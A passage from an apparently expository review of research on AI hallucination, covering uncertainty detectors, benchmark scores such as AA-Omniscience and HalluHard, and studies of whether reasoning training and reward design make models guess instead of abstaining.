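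Other detectors use a model's state rather than the text it generates. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict, for example, whether a question is unanswerable. In a related method, P(True), researchers show the model its own answer in a new conversation, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability of "yes". Moon adjusted these probabilities using questions with known answers and had a separate program apply the threshold. At *t* = 0.5, the program answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At *t* = 0.9, it answered only 4%, and 89% of those answers were right. When the same models had to answer every question, they were right on 35% to 61% of them.

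The small open models therefore had some usable information about gaps in their knowledge, even though they failed to apply a stated threshold to it. Using that information required labelled examples of the right kind. At a threshold of 0.75, unadjusted P(True) did worse than abstaining on every question. It again did worse than abstaining on every question when Moon adjusted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from popular to obscure subjects.

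## Benchmark tests of current models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that testers give to many models and grade in the same way. Hallucination rates on benchmarks vary widely, even for closely related models. According to *HalluHard*, models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family reached a rate of about 1% without web search on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented subjects. On HalluHard's own questions, which ask for cited answers in law, research and medicine, and for working code, GPT-5's rate was 72%, so neither figure is its general error rate.

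### Recall without search

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall unaided. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, launched it in November 2025. The company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the revised version that replaced it in October 2026. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

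*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system to turn facts from authoritative sources into questions with one short answer, and to revise or discard bad questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so the system narrowed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests familiarity with a web page rather than with Python. The team also tried the questions on models from many companies to ensure the final set was hard.

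The model being tested gets no documents or tools. Its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the net score is

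100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct answers and *a* the number of questions the model declined. The rate is therefore the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not fully correct. Partially correct answers are included in that total but don't count as hallucinations.

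In December 2026 the leader is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between these figures is the 12% of questions it answered wrongly. It abstained or gave partial answers on another 9%. Wrong answers therefore make up 12/21, or roughly 57%, of its misses (the questions it did not get fully right). Because the published scores are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Leaving partial answers aside, about 13% of the answers Fable 5.2 gives are wrong.

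Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rates on the leaderboard, at about 4% each. They must be a good deal less accurate than Fable 5.2, which has the three highest net scores at different effort settings, the lowest being 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate and 70% accuracy would answer 1.2% of the questions wrongly and rank first with a net score of about 69. To rank below the three Fable 5.2 entries, the Gemini models can't have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly.

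LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%. With only 1.7 billion parameters, it is unlikely to know many of the answers, so its rate is presumably low because it declines most of the questions.

In results from the original test, accuracy and the hallucination rate are only loosely connected. The table compares three models from the November 2025 launch with Fable 5.2. The shares of wrong answers and some of the net scores are calculated from published figures.

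| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Wrong share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | v1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch but gave more wrong answers than right ones. Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, although it gives far fewer wrong answers. Ranking these models by hallucination rate would therefore suggest that Anthropic's best model had become worse in a year.

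Accuracy depends mostly on how much a model has learned, whereas the share of misses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions depends on what the model does when it doesn't know. A well-informed model may also find it harder to choose between guessing and abstaining on the questions it misses, because it half remembers something about many of them. HalluHard reports a related pattern from a side experiment with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others, worded the same way, about real but obscure ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and make things up about the obscure ones. HalluHard suggests that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to make a guess worthwhile. That could explain why a model as knowledgeable as Fable 5.2 so often guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but the experiment used earlier models.

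Which model is better for a user again depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose one of the Gemini 4 models answers 60% of the questions correctly. A 4% rate on the remaining 40% would mean it gets 1.6% of all questions wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *p* points, its score per 100 questions is 60 − 1.6*p* and Fable 5.2's is 79 − 12*p*. These are equal when *p* is about 1.8, so someone for whom a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good would be slightly better off with the Gemini model.

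Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its overall Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. This gives developers some reason to train models to abstain, which is what Kalai and colleagues wanted from benchmarks. But a model can also lose points by learning more answers. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate, the share of misses that are wrong answers, would rise to 60%. Its contribution to the index would fall from 10.04 points to 10.00.

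Models have still improved a great deal on this kind of test. At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, the score for declining every question, and the best score was 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, summed this up by saying that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Fable 5.2's score of 67 comes from a revised question set on which most models score lower than on the original, so easier questions can't explain the gain. Part of the gain may be a selection effect, since the team chose the original questions partly because models at the time found them difficult.

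Models have not improved at the same rate in knowledge and in declining to guess. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reported that the model showed more knowledge than its peers on AA-Omniscience but gave wrong answers more often and less often indicated that it did not know.

### PersonQA and the worry about reasoning models

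The worry that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models dates to 2025, when OpenAI's reasoning models were tested on PersonQA, the company's set of questions about people. o3 hallucinated on about 33% of the questions, according to The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*, and the smaller o4-mini on 36%, according to OpenAI's gpt-oss model card. These results were surprising because people had expected a model that checks its steps to make fewer factual errors.

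The result is weaker evidence against reasoning than it appears. Working through intermediate steps can help with a calculation, but it can't supply a birthday the model never learned. The figures are also shares of all questions, so they depend on how readily a model answers. o3 differed from earlier models in its training data and much else, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Isolating it would require testing one model with its thinking mode on and off.

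The Day After AI reports that OpenAI published no PersonQA results for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, so that benchmark can't show whether the problem has since gone away. The nearest substitute is SimpleQA, where gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, mainly because it abstained more often. Both are reasoning models, so training a model to reason does not inevitably lead to a high error rate on recall questions.

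### Long conversations with citations

HalluHard imitates a common use of chatbots, in which people ask for an explanation with references and then follow up. It has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on coding. Another model plays the user and writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

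To save money, the researchers used 100 starting questions from each of the three non-coding fields and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per field and 4,500 per model. A claim passes only if the cited source exists and supports it. One claim with a correct citation to the SimpleQA paper failed because it described the benchmark's questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, while the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A true claim with the wrong reference also fails, so these rates don't measure how many statements are false.

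Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the researchers judged each one as a whole. An answer fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, such as a function missing from the named library. HalluHard's average therefore combines a share of claims in the other three fields with a share of answers in coding. The table gives the percentages for some of the models tested.

| Model | Coding | Legal cases | Medical guidelines | Research questions | Average |
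|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 61.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 79.5 |

Search helped Claude Opus 4.5 most with research papers and medical guidelines, but its hallucination rate on code rose slightly. Search reduced faulty references much more than unsupported content. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still weren't supported by the source they cited. For GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, the share with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.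 A user who finds that a cited paper exists has therefore learned little about whether it supports the claim. The researchers attribute some of the unsupported content to the models being unable to open PDFs from their search results, since many papers are available mainly in that format.

In the fields with citations, the hallucination rate rose as the conversation continued. A model's earlier answers are part of its input for the next one, so a mistake can spread. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. In coding, the rate fell as the conversation continued. Those conversations started with broad requests to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left the model less room to invent things.

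These results date from February 2026 and cover models released in 2025. They predate Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so "30% with search" was the best result as of early 2026. Larger and newer models generally did better within each company's range (GPT-5.2 without thinking averaged 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5), so current models would probably improve on that result, but HalluHard provides no basis for estimating by how much.

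### Answers based on a document

Tests of source faithfulness give the model the source text, so it doesn't need to remember anything. Google's FACTS benchmark includes one such test, called grounding, and three others. The parametric test consists of factual questions without search, the search test allows the model to search, and the multimodal test uses images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these accuracy scores from December 2025. The averages for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are calculated from their scores on the four tests.

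| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 51.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored about the same when answering from a supplied document, but Gemini scored 20 points higher when answering from memory. A model's ability to recall facts therefore does not reliably predict whether it will stick to a supplied text. Claude Opus 4.5 was far behind both models on recall but much closer to them when it could search.

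A response that isn't correct may be an abstention, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of 68.8% doesn't support the Hacks/Hackers interpretation that the best AI gets facts wrong about a third of the time. The distinction matters most for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 30.6% on the parametric part of FACTS. It declined about a third of the questions in the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, so many of its responses not counted as correct on FACTS were probably abstentions as well.

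Another test of faithfulness is Vectara's leaderboard, on which models summarize documents and a classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, checks the summaries for information that the source doesn't contain. The Day After AI reports that by late 2025 the lowest hallucination rate on the original test was about 0.6%, for AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B. Vectara then found that the top models' scores were too close for the test to distinguish them, and it introduced a new test with a richer set of documents and a different evaluation method. The widely quoted figures of around 1% come from the original test, which Vectara retired as too easy, so they are a poor estimate for long or technical documents.

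A rate that low is also hard to trust because the classifier makes mistakes. *FaithBench*, which tested summaries by ten models of the GPT-4o generation, had human experts label cases on which popular automatic detectors disagreed. Most detectors were right on only about 50% of them. The researchers chose these cases because they were difficult, so detectors do better on ordinary summaries. Still, when only one summary in a hundred contains a hallucination, a few misjudged cases can change a model's rank.

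Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a newer test from Artificial Analysis and the legal software company Harvey, scores hallucinations more strictly. It has 120 legal tasks in 24 practice areas, and three judges compare the finished work with the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This scoring is closer to how a law firm would treat an invented clause than averaging over hundreds of claims would be.

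### Why scores are hard to compare

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. With web search, GPT-5 in thinking mode answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the benchmark's questions may themselves contain errors, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Test developers therefore look for harder questions, often by checking which ones current models fail. The resulting error rates are useful for ranking models and tracking progress, but they don't apply to everyday use, because most people don't ask questions like what the heating value of coal coke is.

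Automatic judges add another source of error. For HalluHard, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims by hand. The judge, based on GPT-5-mini, matched their agreed verdict on 97.0% of references. On whether the source supported the claim, it matched them 87.9% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. An older judging method that uses only snippets of search results matched them 81.8% of the time. Disagreement on one claim in eight could easily account for a gap of two or three points between models, but not for the 30-point drop when Opus 4.5 used search. The students checked only ten answers, all to research questions, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain.

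The short answers in AA-Omniscience are easier to grade, but a language model still grades them. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it matched human grading better than three alternatives, and the current version uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. AA-Omniscience has a single grader, whereas Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges for some of its other tests to reduce the risk that a judge favours models from its own family.

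Revising a benchmark can change models' scores even when the models themselves have not changed. For AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had made public, added new ones and corrected others. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. It also compared 86 models' scores on the new public questions with their scores on the private ones. The scores differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so there was no sign at launch that developers had trained on the public questions.

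Companies revise their own figures too, sometimes within hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement page. Early in the afternoon, the page gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. the rates were 2% and 9.4%. Astra's rate was about two thirds lower than Sol's in the first version and almost four fifths lower in the second. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. It has since changed the hallucination figure again. Anyone who quotes such a rate should give the date they read it.

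Each score also applies to a particular effort setting. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.2's accuracy changes little, from 77% at high effort to 78% at the next setting and 79% at maximum. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so more effort did not consistently lower it. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, but it cited 1,073 different sources at high effort and 734 at low. With a similar error rate, the longer answers contain more mistakes.

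## Controlled comparisons: does thinking before answering help?

The claim that reasoning models hallucinate more can mean three things. The first is that the reasoning models people use make more errors than other models, which can be tested by comparing finished models. The second is that reasoning training causes the errors, and testing this requires comparing one model before and after that training. The third is that a model makes more errors when it thinks for longer, and testing this requires running the same model at different settings. OpenAI's PersonQA results for o3 and o4-mini, which started the worry, compare finished models.

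### Comparing finished models

The most studied pair comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, answers directly, and DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, is a reasoning model developed from the same base.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek's V3 with its reasoning model R1 on six sets of questions that call for long answers, such as requests for a biography. An automatic checker called VeriScore split each answer into claims, searched Google for each claim and checked whether the results supported it. On average, the search results supported 55.0% of V3's claims and 44.7% of R1's. The gap was larger between two models from Alibaba's Qwen team, with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Both reasoning models did worse than their counterparts on all six sets.

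QwQ-32B made more supported claims per answer than its counterpart (27.3 against 21.9), along with more unsupported ones. R1 made fewer supported claims than V3. GPT-4o rated QwQ-32B's answer more helpful than its counterpart's 68% of the time and R1's more helpful than V3's 55% of the time, so a less factual answer can still be rated more helpful.

Two other papers tested the same DeepSeek pair on shorter tasks. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used factual questions with short answers. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), also titled *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, used three hallucination benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, HalluQA is a Chinese-language test scored in the same way, and HaluEval tests whether the model can tell a correct answer from a false one. Higher scores are better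 throughout the table.

| Test | Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct answers | 23.8% | 28.5% | Yao and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Correct answers | 76.8% | 79.0% | Yao and colleagues |
| Six long-answer sets | Supported claims | 55.0% | 44.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% | Li and Ng |
| HaluEval | Correct judgements | 70.6% | 51.8% | Li and Ng |
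| HalluQA | Truthful answers | 59.1% | 51.1% | Li and Ng |

R1 was better than V3 at recalling single facts and worse at everything else in the table, so whether it hallucinates more depends on the test. A long answer gives a model room to add unrequested claims, while a one-line answer does not.

The pattern also differs between companies. In Li and Ng's results, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 3 to 8 points higher than GPT-4o on all three hallucination benchmarks, which doesn't fit the paper's alternative title. Some of the other scores are suspiciously low. Random guessing would score about 50% on HaluEval, but QwQ-32B scored 29.6% and one small reasoning model scored 11.6%. These models may have misclassified plausible false answers as correct, but outputs that ended early or didn't follow the required format could produce the same scores.

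None of these comparisons isolates reasoning, because the models in each pair also differ in training data, rewards and training methods.

### Comparing training recipes

To teach a model to reason, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples that include long reasoning traces. When another model wrote the examples, researchers call this distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The problems are mostly mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check automatically.

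Yao and colleagues sorted 12 reasoning models by recipe and compared each with a counterpart that doesn't reason. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Recipe | Pairs | Change on SimpleQA | Change on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Supervised only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

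All four models trained with the full recipe improved on both tests. The models trained with only half of it mostly got worse, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45.4% to 15.5%.

These figures measure accuracy, which can fall without hallucination rising. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about fear, DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning only, repeated the same invented line until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. A language model acting as judge found such repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's failures on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full recipe. In a further 4.6% of DeepMath-Zero's failures, compared with 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, the model settled on one answer in its reasoning trace and then gave a different one. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from unstable training that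 leaves a model unable to finish or to report its own conclusion.

The pairs are also less well matched than they appear in the table. Of the four full-recipe models, only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with the model it was trained from, and its gains were small, at 0.6 and 2.7 points. The researchers compared Qwen3-32B with itself with thinking switched off, which tests the effect of a setting rather than the training recipe. They trained no models themselves, and they acknowledge that a stricter study would control the training data and the number of training steps.

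Calibration followed the same pattern. The team asked each question ten times, used the share of attempts that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap narrowed from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B and widened for the models trained with only half the recipe, by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B. The paper also claims that these models' internal states lost information about their uncertainty, but nearly all the probe results reported as evidence match the models' TriviaQA accuracy to the decimal. This looks like a copying error, so the claim needs a new test.

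Li and Ng disagree with Yao and colleagues less than the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests. The survey presents them as opposing sides because Li and Ng find that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after supervised training. But four of Li and Ng's six pairs involve distilled models, which also did badly in Yao and colleagues' study. The two teams' results conflict mainly on DeepSeek-R1, which they evaluated with different tests.

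Li and Ng also examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to a wrong step in its reasoning. The sample excludes questions that only R1 answered correctly, so it can't show how often reasoning corrected V3's mistakes.

### How rewarding the final answer discourages abstention

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward has the same flaw as right-or-wrong benchmarks, but a training reward changes the model directly. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model makes several attempts at one question. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

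Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, abstaining six times, guessing correctly once and guessing wrongly once. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct guess has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.6, while the wrong guess and the six abstentions each have an advantage of about −0.4. Training therefore penalizes abstentions as much as wrong answers, and the model moves towards guessing.

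If a wrong answer lost a point instead, the average would be zero. The correct guess would have an advantage of 2, the wrong guess −2 and the abstentions 0, so training would no longer push the model away from abstaining.

Li and Ng identify two more problems with a right-or-wrong reward. First, most attempts at a hard question provide no training signal, and a rare success produces a large jump in it. The variance of this signal divided by the square of its average is (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the model's probability of answering correctly. This ratio is 1 when *p* is one half and 99 when *p* is 1%. Second, if a model always gives the same wrong answer, every attempt earns zero, so the reward never pushes it away from that answer. This shows how reinforcement learning can leave a confident error in place, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning creates such errors.

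### What happens to models' refusals

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested how reinforcement learning affects abstention by comparing the same models before and after training. They used four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. For the abstention test, they had OpenAI's o3-mini make problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition, and checked 246 of the results by hand. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

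After ordinary reinforcement learning, the four models refused between 0% and 2% of the unanswerable problems, and refusal rates had dropped by more than 80% in some cases. One problem describes a set of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, gives the average after somebody erases one, and asks which number was erased. The problem can't be answered without knowing where the sequence starts, but one model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

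The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the model a point for each one it refused to answer. The table compares the two versions of training.

| Model | Refused unanswerable maths, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Refused unanswerable factual questions, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
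| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse, and they carried this over from mathematics to factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Since the training method stayed the same, this is good evidence that much of the failure to refuse was caused by the content of the training problems and whether refusing was rewarded.

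Retraining also lowered accuracy, by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems and mostly by less than 5 points on other tests. All five tests with answerable questions were in mathematics, so they don't show how often the retrained models would refuse factual questions they could have answered. A refusal rate of 99% would be less impressive if the models also refused easy factual questions.

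*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss on a broader set of questions. The benchmark has over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and others leave out something essential, such as how much Prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the owner hasn't stated its weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they came from. Often the trace included doubts, but the answer then filled in the missing information as if the user had supplied it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't report it.

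Both reasoning models in that comparison learned by imitating traces from other models, so the 24% figure is weak evidence about models whose training also included reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues examined reinforcement learning separately, using Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Post-training overall made these models abstain more, except when the context lacked essential details, but the final reinforcement learning stage reduced abstention. The grader, a small language model, matched human labels 88% of the time, and most of the models date from 2024.

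*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from such studies that reasoning models have more trouble than other models recognizing and declining unanswerable questions. This is the best-supported effect of reasoning training on reliability. It doesn't show that reasoning training makes models worse at recognizing gaps in their own knowledge, which is a different ability.

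### Rewarding factual answers

If the reward is the problem, changing it should help. Li and Ng added a check on the reasoning itself. A verifier compares each sentence in the trace with passages from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The method adds the average score to the reward for a correct final answer. It also adjusts the training signal for each sentence, so a sound step can be reinforced even when the final answer is wrong.

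With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Ordinary GRPO on the same mixture of factual and mathematical questions did worse on both HaluEval and MATH-500, so the added questions alone don't explain the improvement. A small model can therefore get better at reasoning while hallucinating less, at least on these tests.

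Long answers are harder to reward because a model can find ways to score well without being useful. Chen and colleagues used the reward

*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μB*,

where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number that VeriScore found support for. *B* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise, and *λ* and *μ* set the weights for detail and relevance. Because of the extra 1 in the first term, an answer consisting of one supported claim scores only 0.5, while ten supported claims out of ten score 0.91.

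The relevance term was necessary. In early experiments, when the team asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. When the reward covered only support and detail, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 74.5%, but the judge preferred the trained model's answers only 36.9% of the time. When the reward covered support and relevance, 68.1% of claims were supported and the judge preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time. Unsupported claims fell from about 22 per answer to 11.

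The model in this experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, began to reason only after training, so a model can learn to produce long reasoning traces and become more factual at the same time. But the experiment changed the reasoning and the reward together, so it doesn't show how much either contributed. VeriScore also provided the final score, a faster version of it provided the training reward, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

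A reward can also favour calibrated confidence, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025), which Yu and colleagues cite as evidence that rewards affect willingness to answer. Suppose the model states a confidence *q* with each answer, and the reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus the squared gap between *q* and that result. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

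*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²],

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01 if the model says it is 10% confident, and about −0.63 if it says 90%. The model still gains slightly by guessing, but it has to label the guess as one.

In a comparison that Yu and colleagues review, Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran the Qwen3 model with thinking on and off. Thinking improved the results overall but turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Their remedy, from July 2026, is a training method called mixed-mode advantage regularization, which, as its name indicates, uses both modes to calculate the advantages of a model's attempts. Yu and colleagues don't count the comparison as a clean test of thinking, because the prompts and the way the model picked its words also differed between modes.

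### Switching thinking on

Running the same model with thinking on and off keeps its training constant. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) did this with five models, without web search, in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, which mostly require a single fact, and 824 from FRAMES, which often require several. One FRAMES question asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

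The table gives percentages with thinking off, then on. "Wrong" is the percentage of all questions answered incorrectly. The last column is the percentage of answers given that were incorrect, calculated from the published figures.

| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 12.6 → 28.6 | 29.1 → 59.3 | 70 → 67 |
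| Claude Sonnet 4, SimpleQA | 23.0 → 27.8 | 37.5 → 46.0 | 62 → 62 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 95 → 90 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 92 → 91 |
| GPT-5 mini, FRAMES | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 | 74 → 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 16.9 → 51.0 | 25.1 → 34.7 | 60 → 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, FRAMES | 50.4 → 54.6 | 42.0 → 38.4 | 45 → 41 |
| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 | 89 → 69 |
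| Qwen3-14B, FRAMES | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 | 81 → 65 |

On SimpleQA, thinking seems to have mainly changed how many questions Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted. Qwen3-8B went from answering 81% of them to 33%, and the share of all questions it answered wrongly fell by 47 points. Gemini went from 42% to 88%, and its share rose by 30 points. When either model did answer, it was about as likely to be wrong as before. Only GPT-5 mini's answers became much more reliable.

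On FRAMES, all five models got more questions right with reasoning, and the answers they gave were less often wrong. Reasoning can be expected to help a model combine facts it already knows, for example by working out that Picasso died in 1973 and then looking for an album from that year.

The "off" setting for GPT-5 mini was its minimal effort level, which may still allow a little reasoning. Most models' prompts also included an instruction to answer only when sure, but those for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, because with that instruction the two models declined more than 80% of the questions. The rows are therefore better for comparing each model across settings than for comparing different models.

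HalluHard compared GPT-5.2, a newer model, with and without thinking on long answers with citations. Its average hallucination rate was 58.8% without thinking and 53.8% with it, a modest improvement compared with the improvement from web search.

### Thinking for longer

Zhao and colleagues also ran 12 reasoning models with increasing amounts of thinking, which is a different change from switching thinking on. They adjusted the effort setting or the limit on thinking tokens in models that had one. For the others, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which made it continue.

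Only Gemini 2.5 Flash became consistently more accurate, and its gains stopped once it had enough room to finish its reasoning. On FRAMES, GPT-5 mini gained about 5 points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort, although its traces became three times as long. o4-mini's reasoning became ten times as long with almost no change in accuracy.

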